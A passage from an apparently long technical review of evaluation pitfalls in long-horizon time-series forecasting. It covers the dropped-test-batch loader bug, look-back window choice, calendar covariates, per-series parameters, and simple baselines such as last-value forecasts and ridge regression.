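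The reason seems to be that the end of the ETTh2 test period is unusually hard to forecast. The figures fit T = 336, the horizon that Qiu and colleagues use to illustrate the fault, and at that horizon one can recover the average error on the dropped windows. For PatchTST at batch size 128, it is

(0.4203 × 2,545 − 0.3750 × 2,432) / 113 ≈ 1.40

The same calculation gives 1.21 for DLinear and 0.84 for FEDformer. All three models do much worse on those 113 windows than on the rest, but FEDformer does the least badly. Those windows make up less than 5% of the total, but they are enough to put FEDformer ahead.

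### Where the error came from and how far it spread

Luke Darlow of the University of Edinburgh found the fault, which was made public in the code repository for FITS, a small linear forecaster that works on the frequencies in a series. The notice there traces the fault to the original Informer code and lists PatchTST, DLinear, Autoformer, FEDformer and FiLM among the projects that inherited it. It originally listed TimesNet and iTransformer too, but a later note says that both test with a batch size of 1, so neither drops any test data.

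The FITS developers' fix takes two changes. The first, a single line, makes the data loader, the code that assembles the batches, keep the incomplete last batch. This alone causes a crash, because the next step stacks all the batches into one array, which requires them to be the same size. The second change joins the batches end to end. The developers suggest that this crash may be why everyone was dropping the last batch.

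They also retrained several baselines from fresh copies of the official code, with the loader corrected and almost all the original settings kept. On ETTh1, the MSE changed as follows:

| MSE on ETTh1 | T = 96 | T = 192 | T = 336 | T = 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear, published | 0.375 | 0.405 | 0.439 | 0.472 |
| DLinear, rerun | 0.384 | 0.443 | 0.446 | 0.504 |
| FEDformer, published | 0.376 | 0.420 | 0.459 | 0.506 |
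| FEDformer, rerun | 0.375 | 0.427 | 0.459 | 0.484 |

On ETTh1, DLinear beats FEDformer at all four horizons in the published figures but loses at three of them in the reruns. This further weakens the 2022 result on that dataset, although the reruns did not include NLinear, the best linear model there. On Traffic, DLinear still leads by a wide margin in the reruns, with an error of 0.413 at T = 96 compared with FEDformer's 0.573.

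The loader probably does not account for all of these changes. At T = 192, the usual batch sizes up to 128 drop only one window from ETTh1, and that window would need an MSE above 100 to raise DLinear's average from 0.405 to 0.443. FEDformer's error at T = 720 fell when the missing windows were restored. New training runs also use new seeds and sometimes new software, so the batch-size experiment on ETTh2 is a cleaner measure of the loader's effect.

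*SparseTSF* (2024) also reports that the fault made results on ETTh1 and ETTh2 look better when batches were large, and made relatively little difference on other datasets. This is expected from the number of windows dropped. On ETTm1, for example, a batch size of 512 drops 49 of the 10,801 test windows at T = 720, less than half a percent.

Many later comparisons correct the data loader so that it no longer drops the last test batch. *Aurora* (2025) keeps that batch for every baseline, and *PSformer* (2024) reruns PatchTST and another Transformer, PDF, to remove the fault. *PSformer* also identifies the fault in the code of Time-LLM, a forecaster built on a language model, but still lists that model's published forecast errors.

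The fault persists in some code. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026) checked the official repositories of small forecasting models in September 2026. DLinear's code now keeps the last batch, but the code for FreTS, Amplifier, PITS, TimeKAN and xPatch still dropped it by default. So did RLinear's code, which predates the bug report. The xPatch developers say they keep the fault to match published baselines, and they point to separate results without it.

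Matching old numbers in this way can also introduce other differences. In one table, *xPatch* (2024) repeats DLinear's published ETTh1 errors. The caption gives a 96-step look-back window for all models, but those errors come from DLinear with 336 steps.

### Choosing settings on the test split

A model also gains an unfair advantage if its designers use test errors to decide when to stop training or which configuration to keep. The clearest documented cases come from neighbouring fields. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019) found shared code that chose the number of training epochs by evaluating on the test data. In anomaly detection, the FITS developers point out that the code for Anomaly Transformer sets the detection threshold using the test set. The nearest examples in the linear-versus-Transformer dispute are milder and openly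 reported, such as choosing the best of three linear models, or the best of six window lengths, by test error.

The harm from tuning on the test set depends on whether every model is tuned that way. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) tested both cases in an experiment outside forecasting. Tuning one model on the test set while its opponent kept its validation-tuned score gave the first model a large and deliberate advantage. When all the models were tuned on the test set, only two changed rank. Rankings may therefore be fairly robust when every model shares the mistake, but the reported errors will still be too low, and the result may not carry over to a forecasting dataset with one short test period.

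### Normalising each window

The window normalisation that PatchTST uses comes on top of the dataset scaling described above. If μ and σ are the window's own mean and standard deviation and f is the model inside the normalisation, the forecast is

ŷ = σ f((x − μ)/σ) + μ

If every value in the window doubles and then rises by 5, the forecast also doubles and then rises by 5. This protects a model when the level of a series has drifted since training. But the model receives only the window's shape, so it cannot learn that an unusually high level tends to fall back towards a long-run average.

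*TIMERECIPE* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that PatchTST, iTransformer and FITS normalise each window, while DLinear, Autoformer and Informer do not. A table that compares PatchTST with DLinear therefore compares normalised with unnormalised forecasts, as well as attention with a linear layer. Without normalisation, PatchTST has a higher error than DLinear in most settings, as the previous section described.

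The effect of normalisation varies with the model. Ait Yahia and colleagues cite *SparseTSF*'s finding that normalisation matters on ETTh1 and ETTh2 but has little effect on Electricity and Traffic. Yet PatchTST without normalisation did worse than DLinear at every horizon on Traffic. A researcher who wants to separate the effect of normalisation from that of architecture therefore has to run both models with and without normalisation.

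*TIMERECIPE* varies normalisation, decomposition, the choice of token and the type of network separately, and runs more than 10,000 experiments on their combinations. Zhao and colleagues report that some combinations beat the best published models, which suggests that the published models mix good and bad choices. *Beyond Holistic Models* (2026) takes a similar approach.

### Calendar inputs

Moretti and colleagues measure the effect of unmatched inputs most directly. They used four datasets (Electricity, Weather, Traffic and Solar) and trained every neural network with three seeds. Unless stated otherwise, their results use a look-back window of 96 steps and T = 96. To test the effect of inputs, they kept each model's hyperparameters fixed and only added or removed calendar covariates, such as the time of day, encoded as sine waves.

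| MSE, without → with calendar inputs | Electricity | Traffic | Solar |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.195 → 0.193 | 0.648 → 0.609 | 0.285 → 0.246 |
| PatchTST | 0.134 → 0.128 | 0.383 → 0.355 | 0.225 → 0.196 |
| iTransformer | 0.167 → 0.154 | 0.444 → 0.409 | 0.221 → 0.197 |
| Crossformer | 0.141 → 0.139 | 0.540 → 0.548 | 0.177 → 0.176 |
| Plain Transformer | 0.155 → 0.136 | 0.479 → 0.417 | 0.206 → 0.196 |

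The original iTransformer receives calendar inputs, while the original PatchTST, DLinear and Crossformer (a Transformer with attention over both time and series) do not. On Traffic, calendar inputs improve DLinear by 6%, PatchTST by 7% and the plain Transformer by 13%. They can also change how models rank. On Electricity, the plain Transformer beats Crossformer when both receive calendar inputs but loses to it when neither does.

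Comparisons along the rows of this table are safer than comparisons down the columns. PatchTST's 0.383 on Traffic is far below the 0.477 that Nie and colleagues reported with a 96-step window, also without covariates, so some other setting must differ. The comparison within each row does not depend on what that setting is.

Two models given the same inputs may not be able to make equal use of them. DLinear received the calendar values for only the last step of its window, and a linear model can only add a calendar term to its forecast. It cannot weight Friday's history differently from Tuesday's, as a Transformer can. Adding calendar values improved DLinear's MAE on Traffic by only 1%, from 0.395 to 0.391, compared with 7% for PatchTST. This difference in ability comes from the architectures and is fair to compare, provided both models had the information.

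Extra inputs can make forecasts less accurate. Moretti and colleagues also tested Chronos-2, a forecaster pretrained on many datasets and applied here without retraining. On Traffic with a 96-step window, adding the covariates raised its MSE from 0.564 to 0.726.

### Global, local and hybrid parameters

Many recent networks are hybrids of global and local models. They share most of their parameters across series but learn a few for each one, such as a short vector that the network receives along with the input window. This vector lets the network treat each of the 321 clients in Electricity differently. It also ties the model to those clients, because a new client has no trained vector.

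Papers often do not state whether a model learns separate parameters for each series. Moretti and colleagues had to read the code to discover that TimeMixer, a feedforward network that works at several time resolutions, does so in its normalisation step. They removed these per-series parameters from the models that had them and added them to iTransformer, which had none.

| MSE, global → hybrid | Electricity | Weather | Traffic |
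|---|---|---|---|
| TimeMixer | 0.180 → 0.151 | 0.178 → 0.164 | 0.463 → 0.464 |
| iTransformer | 0.154 → 0.139 | 0.170 → 0.154 | 0.409 → 0.435 |
| Crossformer | 0.146 → 0.141 | 0.164 → 0.154 | 0.512 → 0.540 |
| Plain Transformer | 0.151 → 0.136 | 0.177 → 0.153 | 0.392 → 0.417 |

On Electricity, these few parameters cut TimeMixer's error by 16% and change how it ranks against iTransformer. TimeMixer has slightly lower error when both models are used as designed (0.151 against 0.154), but iTransformer has clearly lower error when both are global (0.154 against 0.180) or both are hybrid (0.139 against 0.151).

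The effect of giving each series its own parameters depends on the data. In Weather, the series are different physical quantities, such as temperature and humidity, so there is little reason to expect one set of weights to suit them all. In Traffic, all 862 series measure the same thing on different roads. Separate parameters raised the error of all four models on this dataset, perhaps by encouraging overfitting. The rise was negligible for TimeMixer and 5 to 6% for the other three.

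The same contrast is sharper for linear forecasters. On Weather, DLinear's MSE is 0.196 with shared weights and 0.161 with separate weights for each series, while on Traffic the two versions are almost equal (0.648 and 0.647). A hybrid DLinear, which adds a learned vector for each series to the shared weights, scores 0.198 on Weather, no better than the shared-weight version. In a linear model, this vector can only shift a series' forecasts by a constant, whereas in a non-linear network it can change how the network responds to the input window. Making every model in a comparison hybrid would therefore help the neural networks and do almost nothing for the linear ones.

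### Changing one part at a time

For their main comparison, Moretti and colleagues built a simple reference network. It normalises the input window, adds the calendar inputs and a vector for each series, processes the result over time, and turns it into a forecast with a linear layer. Only the part that processes time changes between versions. It can be a feedforward network, a convolutional network (which applies the same small filter along the window), a recurrent network or one of two kinds of attention. They tuned the size of each network and compared these versions with published models and with linear models fitted by least squares, using a 336-step window for all datasets except Solar.

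| MSE at T = 96, look-back window 336 | Electricity | Weather | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, global | 0.140 | 0.174 | 0.410 |
| Least squares, local | 0.134 | **0.144** | 0.426 |
| DLinear | 0.140 | 0.173 | 0.407 |
| Reference: feedforward | 0.129 | 0.148 | 0.376 |
| Reference: convolutional | 0.130 | 0.148 | 0.364 |
| Reference: Transformer | 0.129 | 0.149 | 0.362 |
| TimeMixer | 0.129 | 0.147 | 0.373 |
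| PatchTST | **0.125** | 0.148 | **0.345** |

PatchTST has the lowest error on Traffic, 15% below DLinear's, and this time a longer history or extra inputs cannot explain the gap. Its lead over the other neural networks is less secure, because the reference Transformer has a slightly lower error at the three longer horizons. Both models' errors are still 5 to 11% below DLinear's at those horizons, which supports the earlier finding that linear forecasters are weaker on this dataset.

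It is much less clear that attention explains the Transformer's advantage over the linear models. The convolutional version has no attention, yet its error on Traffic is 0.364 against the Transformer's 0.362, a difference smaller than the standard deviation over seeds. Even the feedforward version closes most of the gap between DLinear and the Transformer. All these networks have non-linearity, which the linear models lack. The recurrent version is hard to compare with the others because its Traffic error for the same horizon is 0.390 in the paper's main table and 0.362 in the appendix.

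On Weather, the local least-squares model has the lowest MSE at all four horizons. It is the only model in the table with separate weights for each series, so its lead probably comes more from local parameters than from linearity. Its MAE is higher than PatchTST's (0.209 against 0.195), as one might expect from a model fitted to squared error.

Moretti and colleagues then tested attention between series. Because iTransformer's tokens are whole series, attention is the only way information passes between them. They replaced it with an ordinary feedforward layer, so each series was forecast only from its own past. With a 96-step window and T = 96, the MSE barely changed on Electricity (0.148 with attention, 0.149 without), Weather (0.171 for both) and Traffic (0.393 with, 0.390 without), and it fell on Solar from 0.208 to 0.194 without attention.

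They repeated the test with windows of 96, 336 and 720 steps at four horizons, for 48 settings across the four datasets. The version without attention had the lower MSE in 35 settings, tied in three and lost in ten. Half of the losses came with the 720-step window, including those on Solar at the two shortest horizons. In most of these settings, then, attention added computation to iTransformer without lowering its error. Attention may help more on other data. Qiu and colleagues tested 25 multivariate datasets and found that models that relate the series to one another can do substantially better where the series are strongly correlated.

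### The model card and the case for whole-system benchmarks

To make these choices visible, Moretti and colleagues propose a forecasting model card, a short form to publish with each model. It records the length of the input window, how the model handles missing values, and whether it can forecast series it was not trained on. It also records whether the parameters are global, local or hybrid, which scaling and covariates the model uses, how it processes time and relations between series, and how much computation each of these two steps takes. Their example card for PatchTST lists a 336-step window, global parameters, standardised series with window normalisation, and no covariates.

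With such a card, a reader could have found most of the mismatches in the 2022 comparison and in Hugging Face's reply within a minute or two. The card would not have shown the dropped batch, because it describes the model and has no fields for the data split, training loss, test code or number of tuning trials. Those details need a second record that describes the experiment.

Moretti and colleagues present the card as part of a larger argument that equal tuning is not enough. They are responding to the view that contradictory results come from poor datasets and inconsistent tuning, and would stop if researchers fixed both. That view has good evidence behind it. In *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026) trained about 5,000 networks in hyperparameter searches for eight models on 14 datasets, and no architecture came out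 significantly ahead. Moretti and colleagues accept that correct evaluation has to come first, but reply that errors still changed by up to 16% in the calendar and local-parameter experiments, where the hyperparameters were fixed on both sides. TimeMixer has parameters that iTransformer lacks, and even perfect tuning of both models would not change that.

Another objection is that researchers don't need to know why a model wins. Benchmarks of whole systems have driven rapid progress in other fields, such as ImageNet in image recognition and the CASP experiment in protein structure prediction. In forecasting, the M competitions helped show the value of global models without isolating any component. Moretti and colleagues accept that this approach has merits where components are hard to separate, but call it brittle because it can lead designers towards components that do not help.

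Both sides can be right about different decisions. Someone choosing between two finished packages to forecast Electricity should compare them as they come, and TimeMixer's narrow lead over iTransformer is the relevant result. That result would mislead someone choosing a design to build on, because adding a vector for each series lowers iTransformer's error to 0.139, well below that of either package. The linear-versus-Transformer dispute is about designs, so a whole-system benchmark cannot settle it, however carefully the models are tuned.

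## Choosing how much history each model sees

Researchers disagree about whether the look-back window L is part of the task or part of the model. If it is part of the task, every model should get the same L, just as every model gets the same test period. If it is a hyperparameter, like the learning rate, each model should get the L that suits it. This choice can determine which model wins a comparison, because a longer window helps some models far more than others.

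### What a longer window adds

Suppose an hourly series repeats exactly every week. A linear forecaster with a window of L = 168 hours can predict it without error by putting a weight of 1 on the value from a week earlier and 0 on everything else. *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need* (2025) makes this point with a similar example. With L = 96, the window covers only four days and excludes that value. A linear forecaster could still continue a pure weekly sine wave, which needs only two past values, but it cannot continue an arbitrary weekly pattern.

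On Traffic, the error of SparseTSF, a very small linear forecaster, falls as its input window grows. Ait Yahia and colleagues list its MSE, averaged over the four horizons, as 0.635 with 96 steps, 0.467 with 192, 0.429 with 336 and 0.405 with 720. Going from 96 to 192 steps, which brings a full week into the window, cuts the error by 26%, and going from 192 to 720 cuts it by another 13%. CycleNet-Linear depends less on the window because it stores a repeating cycle for each series among its parameters, and its error falls only from 0.486 to 0.406 between 96 and 720 steps.

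A Transformer may use the same 96-hour window of data better than a linear model does. Four whole days include at least part of a weekend unless they end on a Thursday or Friday. A non-linear model can detect where the weekend falls and weight the readings accordingly, which a linear model cannot do.

Moretti and colleagues ran the same code with both window lengths, and gave all models calendar inputs. At T = 96, the errors changed as follows:

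| MSE, 96 → 336 steps | Electricity | Weather | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.193 → 0.140 | 0.199 → 0.173 | 0.609 → 0.407 |
| PatchTST | 0.128 → 0.125 | 0.174 → 0.148 | 0.355 → 0.345 |
| TimeMixer | 0.151 → 0.129 | 0.164 → 0.147 | 0.464 → 0.373 |
| Reference Transformer | 0.136 → 0.129 | 0.153 → 0.149 | 0.417 → 0.362 |

On Traffic, the longer window lowers DLinear's error by 33% and PatchTST's by 3%, so PatchTST's lead shrinks from 42% to 15%. Other settings may have changed along with the window, but the difference between the two models is too large for that to matter much.

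The window also changes the ranking of the neural networks. On Weather with 96 steps, the reference Transformer is 7% ahead of TimeMixer and 12% ahead of PatchTST. With 336 steps, all three are within 0.002 of one another. Weather has a reading every ten minutes, so 96 steps cover 16 hours, less than one daily cycle.

### When a longer window hurts

A longer window also makes it easier for a model to fit noise. At T = 96, the plain linear model has 9,216 weights with a 96-step window and 69,120 with a 720-step one. The older values may come from a time when the series behaved differently. *LETS Forecast* (2025) reports that the error of DeepEDM, a neural forecaster, fell as the window grew to about 512 steps and then rose, and it attributes the rise to such a shift.

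A longer input can also hurt linear forecasters. On ETTh1, CycleNet-Linear's average MSE fell from 0.433 with 96 input steps to 0.416 with 336, then rose to 0.430 with 720. By contrast, the linear model in *Learning to Difference* (2026) improved almost steadily as its input grew from 48 to 720 steps, with the largest gains at the longest horizon.

The evidence that Transformers overfit is confounded by the choice of other settings. In *Self-Gating Attention for Efficient Time Series Forecasting* (2026), most of the attention methods first improved and then got worse as the window grew, and their results became more variable. But the researchers used two layers, the same model size and the same learning rate for every window length. Zeng and colleagues' window experiment had the same weakness.

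The best length also depends on the data. *Generalizing Multi-Scale Time-Series Modeling with a Single Operator* (2026) tested PatchTST with seven windows from 24 to 720 steps and found the lowest error at 336 on Weather and at 48 on Exchange-Rate. The amount of training data matters too, according to Shi and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026). No single L is therefore likely to be neutral.

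### How 96 steps became the default

TimesNet, a 2023 model that uses the main periods in a series, came with a code repository that many later researchers adopted. Its designers gave every model the same kind of input embedding and output layer, and the same 96-step input window, to make the comparison fair. *xPatch* describes the repository as providing standardised settings and "fairly implemented baselines".

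For DLinear, this was a known handicap. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, the preprint of the study discussed in the previous section, point out that DLinear's designers had tested many windows and warned that it underfits with fewer than 336 steps. They trace what happened to its reported error on Weather at T = 96:

| Source of DLinear's result | Look-back window | MSE |
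|---|---|---|
| Papers on TimesNet, iTransformer, TimeMixer and TimeXer | 96 | 0.195–0.196 |
| Brigato and colleagues, shared settings | 96 | 0.198 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 336 | 0.176 |
| Brigato and colleagues, after a search | chosen from 96 to 512 | 0.168 |

The TimeMixer paper also has a second set of results with searched settings, in which DLinear's error is again 0.176. Nie and colleagues report the same figure, but they copied it from the 2022 paper, so its repetition in the literature is not independent confirmation.

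The longer window seems to account for most of the improvement from 0.196 to 0.168, and the better evidence for this comes from other experiments. When Moretti and colleagues lengthened the window from 96 to 336 steps, DLinear's error fell from 0.199 to 0.173. Ait Yahia and colleagues fitted a linear model by least squares with a 720-step window and got an error of 0.168. Brigato and colleagues also searched over learning rates, which may have contributed a little.

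A difference of 0.028 is large by the standards of this literature. A new model with an MSE of 0.180 would have an error 8% below that of the 96-step DLinear but 7% above that of the tuned one. Anyone who copied the 0.196 into a new table kept DLinear at a disadvantage, even though all the models in that table had windows of the same length.

The bias can be larger when the new model gets a longer window than its baselines. In *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets*, Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues give the example of IRPA, a 2025 method whose designers tried windows of 480, 1,920 and 3,600 steps for their own model but kept all the baselines at 96.

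The ranking of iTransformer and PatchTST also reverses in the averages from TSLib, a widely used benchmark library. With shared settings, iTransformer has the lower average MSE, at 0.342 against 0.373 for PatchTST. After a search over settings for each model, PatchTST is ahead, at 0.305 against 0.317. Brigato and colleagues note that the benchmark's description gives no details of the search or the input windows, so the window may explain only part of the reversal.

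### Tuning the window for every model

Abdelmalak and colleagues ran a more direct test on seven standard datasets (the four ETT sets, Weather, Electricity and Traffic). They tested six models: DLinear, PatchTST, iTransformer, Crossformer, TimeMixer and the feedforward network TSMixer. They ran 20 trials for each combination of model, dataset and horizon, choosing the input length L from 96, 192, 336, 512 and 720 together with the other hyperparameters. They kept the configuration with the lowest validation error and averaged its test results over five seeds.

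They also tested whether the window affects models that mix information between series differently from models that forecast each series separately, building both versions of a model where possible. The separate versions usually did best with long windows, and 96 steps was best in only 11% of cases. For the mixing versions, 96 or 192 steps was best in 55%. A common window of 96 steps therefore tends to favour models that mix the series.

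The clearest reversal is on Weather at T = 96, where they retuned the other hyperparameters for each window. The mixing version of Crossformer is well ahead of the mixing version of TimeMixer with 96 steps of history, but behind it with 336.

Across all seven datasets, the separate version of PatchTST had the best average rank of the ten model versions (2.14), followed by the separate TSMixer (2.71). DLinear averaged 5.43. The separate versions beat the mixing ones in 21 of 28 comparisons. Abdelmalak and colleagues conclude that PatchTST is still the state of the art on these datasets and that the 96-step convention had hidden this.

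Their evidence for the ranking is weaker than their evidence that window preferences differ. PatchTST had the lowest error, or tied for it, on three datasets. On two of these, Electricity and Traffic, its runs exceeded the available memory, so the researchers used figures from the TimeMixer paper. On the third, ETTh1, its error was 0.422, compared with 0.423 for DLinear. Three of the 28 comparisons, all on Traffic, were also decided by memory limits, because one of the two versions could not run.

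Some of the searches probably failed to find good configurations. On ETTh1, iTransformer's average MSE was 0.511, compared with 0.424 in Brigato and colleagues' search. On Weather, DLinear averaged 0.289, while the published errors for a 336-step window average 0.246. Most of that excess comes from T = 96, where the tuned DLinear had an error of 0.374, more than twice the 0.168 in the table above. A search that includes L can still fail, so an error this far above a published one should prompt a rerun.

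### Chaotic systems with linked series

If the standard datasets contain only weak links between series, they give mixing models little to gain. Abdelmalak and colleagues checked this with Granger causality, which measures whether the past of one series helps to predict another. They fitted one linear regression to a series' own past and a second that also included the past of another series, and computed

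F = ((S₁ − S₂) / k) / (S₂ / (N − p))

S₁ and S₂ are the sums of squared errors without and with the other series, k is the number of weights added, p is the number of weights in the larger regression and N is the number of observations. F is close to 1 when the other series adds nothing useful. F averaged 1.40 on the standard datasets with 96 past steps.

For comparison, they simulated six chaotic systems whose equations link the variables, such as a double pendulum. F averaged 88.5 on these, and the same tuning procedure now favoured the mixing versions, which won 18 of 24 comparisons. DLinear was last of the ten on five of the six systems. The table shows the MSE averaged over the four horizons:

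| System | DLinear | Crossformer, separate | Crossformer, mixing | TimeMixer, separate | TimeMixer, mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 0.934 | 0.667 | 0.643 | 0.764 | 0.673 |
| Blinking rotlet | 0.522 | 0.340 | 0.311 | 0.433 | 0.520 |
| Cell cycle | 0.935 | 0.429 | 0.428 | 0.679 | 0.556 |
| Double pendulum | 0.805 | 0.553 | 0.541 | 0.595 | 0.529 |
| Hopfield | 0.690 | 0.335 | 0.316 | 0.622 | 0.245 |
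| Coupled Lorenz | 0.963 | 0.700 | 0.666 | 0.788 | 0.832 |

This is good evidence that the success of linear models on the standard datasets does not carry over to all time series. It is weaker evidence that mixing the series helps, because the separate version of Crossformer closes at least 86% of the gap between DLinear and the mixing version on every system, and nearly all of it on the cell cycle. Most of DLinear's disadvantage here therefore seems to come from its linearity.

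F also doesn't reliably predict which systems benefit from mixing. Its high average comes mainly from the two Lorenz systems. With 30 past steps, F is only 2.9 for the Hopfield system, below the 4.7 for Traffic, yet mixing helps TimeMixer most on Hopfield. The test fits linear regressions, so it can miss non-linear relationships.

The researchers acknowledge that they tested only five window lengths and relied mainly on MSE, and that the results may change with new kinds of model. They also leave open whether the findings from these simulations hold for noisy real data, such as data from financial markets.

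### Reasons to fix the window and reasons to tune it

The main argument for a common window is that models should have the same information. If one model receives two weeks of readings and another four days, a difference in error may come from the extra readings rather than the architecture. A fixed window also suits experiments that aren't about window length. *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* (2026) studied preprocessing, so it held the window at one seasonal cycle, for example 24 steps for hourly data.

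Longer histories also need more memory and computation. With PatchTST's usual patches, 96 steps give 12 tokens and 720 steps give 90, so the number of attention scores rises from 144 to 8,100 for each series. Anyone with limited memory or response time may prefer the best model at 96 steps to a slightly more accurate one at 720.

Some users do not have a long history; a newly installed meter, for example, has no readings from last month. *Enhancing OHLC Data with Timing Features* (2025) describes a similar problem in share trading, where a model that needs M one-minute price records cannot forecast during the first M minutes of the day. Longer windows gave better models in preliminary tests, but the opening minutes are often the most volatile, so the researchers chose 20 records.

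The case for tuning the history length is that in most benchmark datasets the forecaster has the whole past of the series, and choosing how much of it to use is part of building a good model. Nobody who had tried DLinear with 336 steps on Weather would deploy it with 96, so beating the 96-step version is weak evidence of what linear models can do.

A common window also favours some models over others, even though all of them get the same information. A window of 96 steps favours models that can get a lot from a short history, while 720 may favour those that tolerate a long one. For example, in results that Ait Yahia and colleagues reproduce, iTransformer has an average MSE of 0.453 on ETTh1 when every model gets 720 steps, worse than the 0.424 from Brigato and colleagues' search.

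A tuned-window comparison is usually more relevant to the linear-versus-Transformer dispute, because the claims are about what each architecture can achieve. A fixed-window comparison is still useful if the claim is about short histories. A paper can report both. *PHAT* (2026) uses a tuned window for its main results and a common window in a separate table. In that table, the new model has the lowest MSE on ETTh1, but TimeMixer does slightly better on ILI, with an MSE of 2.015 against 2.062.

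### A procedure for choosing and reporting L

1. **State the question.** "Which model forecasts best from four days of readings?" calls for one fixed L. "Which model forecasts this series best?" calls for a tuned L, up to any limit that memory, response time or available history imposes on all the models.

2. **Search the same grid for every model.** The grid should include at least one window longer than the longest important cycle, which for hourly traffic means more than 168 steps. Researchers should choose L by validation error for each dataset and horizon, and retune the learning rate and network size along with it. If the best value is the longest in the grid, they should extend the grid for all the models.

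3. **Keep the forecast dates identical.** Every model should forecast the same validation and test windows whatever its L, with any earlier history coming from the preceding split. A longer window does leave fewer training examples, which is a real cost of using it. On ETTh1 at T = 96, a 720-step model has 7,825 of them and a 96-step model 8,449.

4. **Plot error against L.** Each model should have a curve, with a mark at the L that validation selected. Ait Yahia and colleagues recommend reporting at least one common window and each model's best of 96, 336 and 720, and a curve contains both. It also shows which parts of a ranking depend on the window. In *M²Weather* (2026), for instance, the researchers compared seven models on French weather stations with windows of 24, 48, 72 and 96 hours. One of them, HiSTGNN, had the lowest error at all four lengths, while the order of the others changed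 with the window.

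## Building simple baselines that are hard to beat

Even when all the models share the same data and test windows, and each has a suitable look-back window, the result still depends on which models are compared. A new model can look good because researchers left out a simple method that would have beaten it, or ran that method badly. The baselines below are quick to run, and each can reveal a different weakness in a new model.

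| Baseline | How to configure it | What losing to it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Last value | Nothing to choose | The model loses track of the current level |
| Last season | Try each plausible cycle (24 and 168 steps for hourly data) on the validation split | The model has not learned the main cycle |
| Ridge regression, shared weights | Search the window and the penalty, with and without window normalisation | The extra complexity gains nothing on this data |
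| Ridge regression, separate weights for each series | The same search | The series need different weights |
| Small feedforward network | The same inputs and search as the new model | Attention gains nothing beyond non-linearity |

### Repeating the last value or the last season

The last-value forecast sets every future value equal to the latest reading. The seasonal forecast repeats the latest full cycle of s steps. For step h ahead of time t, the two forecasts are

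ŷ(t+h) = y(t)  and  ŷ(t+h) = y(t + h − ks)

where k is the smallest whole number that takes the index back to t or earlier. The choice of s matters. On hourly traffic data, s = 24 forecasts Saturday from Friday, while s = 168 uses the previous Saturday.

Exchange-Rate shows what a table can hide when it leaves these forecasts out. As described earlier, Zeng and colleagues found that repeating the last value beat every Transformer they tested on this dataset. Exchange rates behave much like a random walk, in which each change is independent of the past and averages zero. The best forecast of a random walk is its latest value, and the error h steps ahead is the sum of h independent changes. If each change has variance σ², the MSE over a horizon of T steps is

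MSE = σ² (T + 1) / 2

This predicts that the error at T = 336 will be 337/97, or about 3.5, times the error at T = 96. The plain linear model's errors with a 96-step window are 0.084 and 0.301, which differ by a factor of 3.6. The prediction is less accurate at T = 720, where the factor is 9.1 rather than the predicted 7.4. When a series is this close to a random walk, hardly any model can do much better than repeating the last value, so a table of Transformer results mostly ranks the models by how much unnecessary error they add.

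The omission still matters in recent work. *Dynamic TMoE* (2026) compares ten models on Exchange-Rate without a last-value baseline. At T = 336, the new model has an MSE of 0.325, 29% below FEDformer's 0.460. But DLinear has the lowest error of the ten, 0.307, and the plain linear model of 2022 had 0.301.

### Fitting a linear forecaster exactly

A linear forecaster does not need step-by-step training, because a formula gives its best weights. Stack the N training windows as the rows of a matrix X, with L columns, and the values that followed them as the rows of Y, with T columns. If the forecaster shares its weights across series, the windows of all the series go into the same X. Let B be the weights, with L rows and T columns, so that the forecasts are XB. (B is the earlier W with its rows and columns swapped.) Least squares chooses B to minimise the sum of squared errors, ‖XB − Y‖². At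 the minimum, the derivative with respect to B is zero:

2Xᵀ(XB − Y) = 0,  so  B = (XᵀX)⁻¹ XᵀY

A column of ones added to X supplies a constant term for each forecast step.

The formula can go wrong when the inputs are strongly correlated, as neighbouring hours usually are. Suppose that two inputs are almost identical and the target is close to their average. Weights of 50 and −49 then fit the training data nearly as well as 0.5 and 0.5, but they greatly amplify any small difference between the inputs. Ridge regression prevents this by adding a penalty on the squared weights, λ‖B‖², which is 4,901λ for the first pair and 0.5λ for the second. The solution becomes

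B = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

where I is the identity matrix. *Machine Learning Advances for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) traces the method to Hoerl and Kennard in 1970, who accepted a small bias in return for more stable weights. Ridge regression shrinks weights towards zero but never sets them exactly to zero.

Tuning λ is cheap. A single decomposition of X splits the inputs into independent directions. If s² is the sum of squares of the data along one of them, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares fit in that direction by

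s² / (s² + λ)

The penalty λ barely changes the weights in directions with plenty of data and shrinks the weights in other directions almost to zero. After the decomposition, each new λ requires only the shrinkage factors and a matrix multiplication, so a researcher can try values from 0.01 to 100,000 and keep the one with the lowest validation error.

A good λ for one dataset may be useless for another, because the right value depends on the scale and amount of data. *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data* (2025) uses λ = 0.5 in all its experiments, while the study described next uses 25,000 on ETTh1 and ETTh2. On ETTh1, 25,000 is of the same order of magnitude as the diagonal entries of XᵀX. With T = 96 and a 720-step window, the dataset has about 55,000 training windows across its seven series, so each diagonal entry is roughly 55,000 on standardised data.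 The cloud study's baseline sensibly forecasts by repeating the last season until it has enough data for a first fit.

### Why DLinear, FITS and NLinear are so alike

*An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (Toner and Darlow, 2024) proved that several popular linear forecasters are equivalent or nearly so. DLinear's moving average is a fixed matrix D times the input window x, so its forecast, W₁Dx + W₂(x − Dx), is a weighted sum of past values. DLinear can also match any linear forecaster with weights A, because setting W₁ = W₂ = A reduces the forecast to Ax.

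FITS takes the Fourier transform of the window, multiplies the resulting complex numbers by learned weights and transforms them back. All three steps are linear, so FITS is a linear forecaster too. It is less obvious that it can produce every linear forecast. FITS outputs L + T values, because it reconstructs the window as well as forecasting, and it represents them with (L + T)/2 + 1 complex numbers. To leave all T forecast values free, it needs at least T of these numbers:

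(L + T)/2 + 1 ≥ T,  or  L ≥ T − 2

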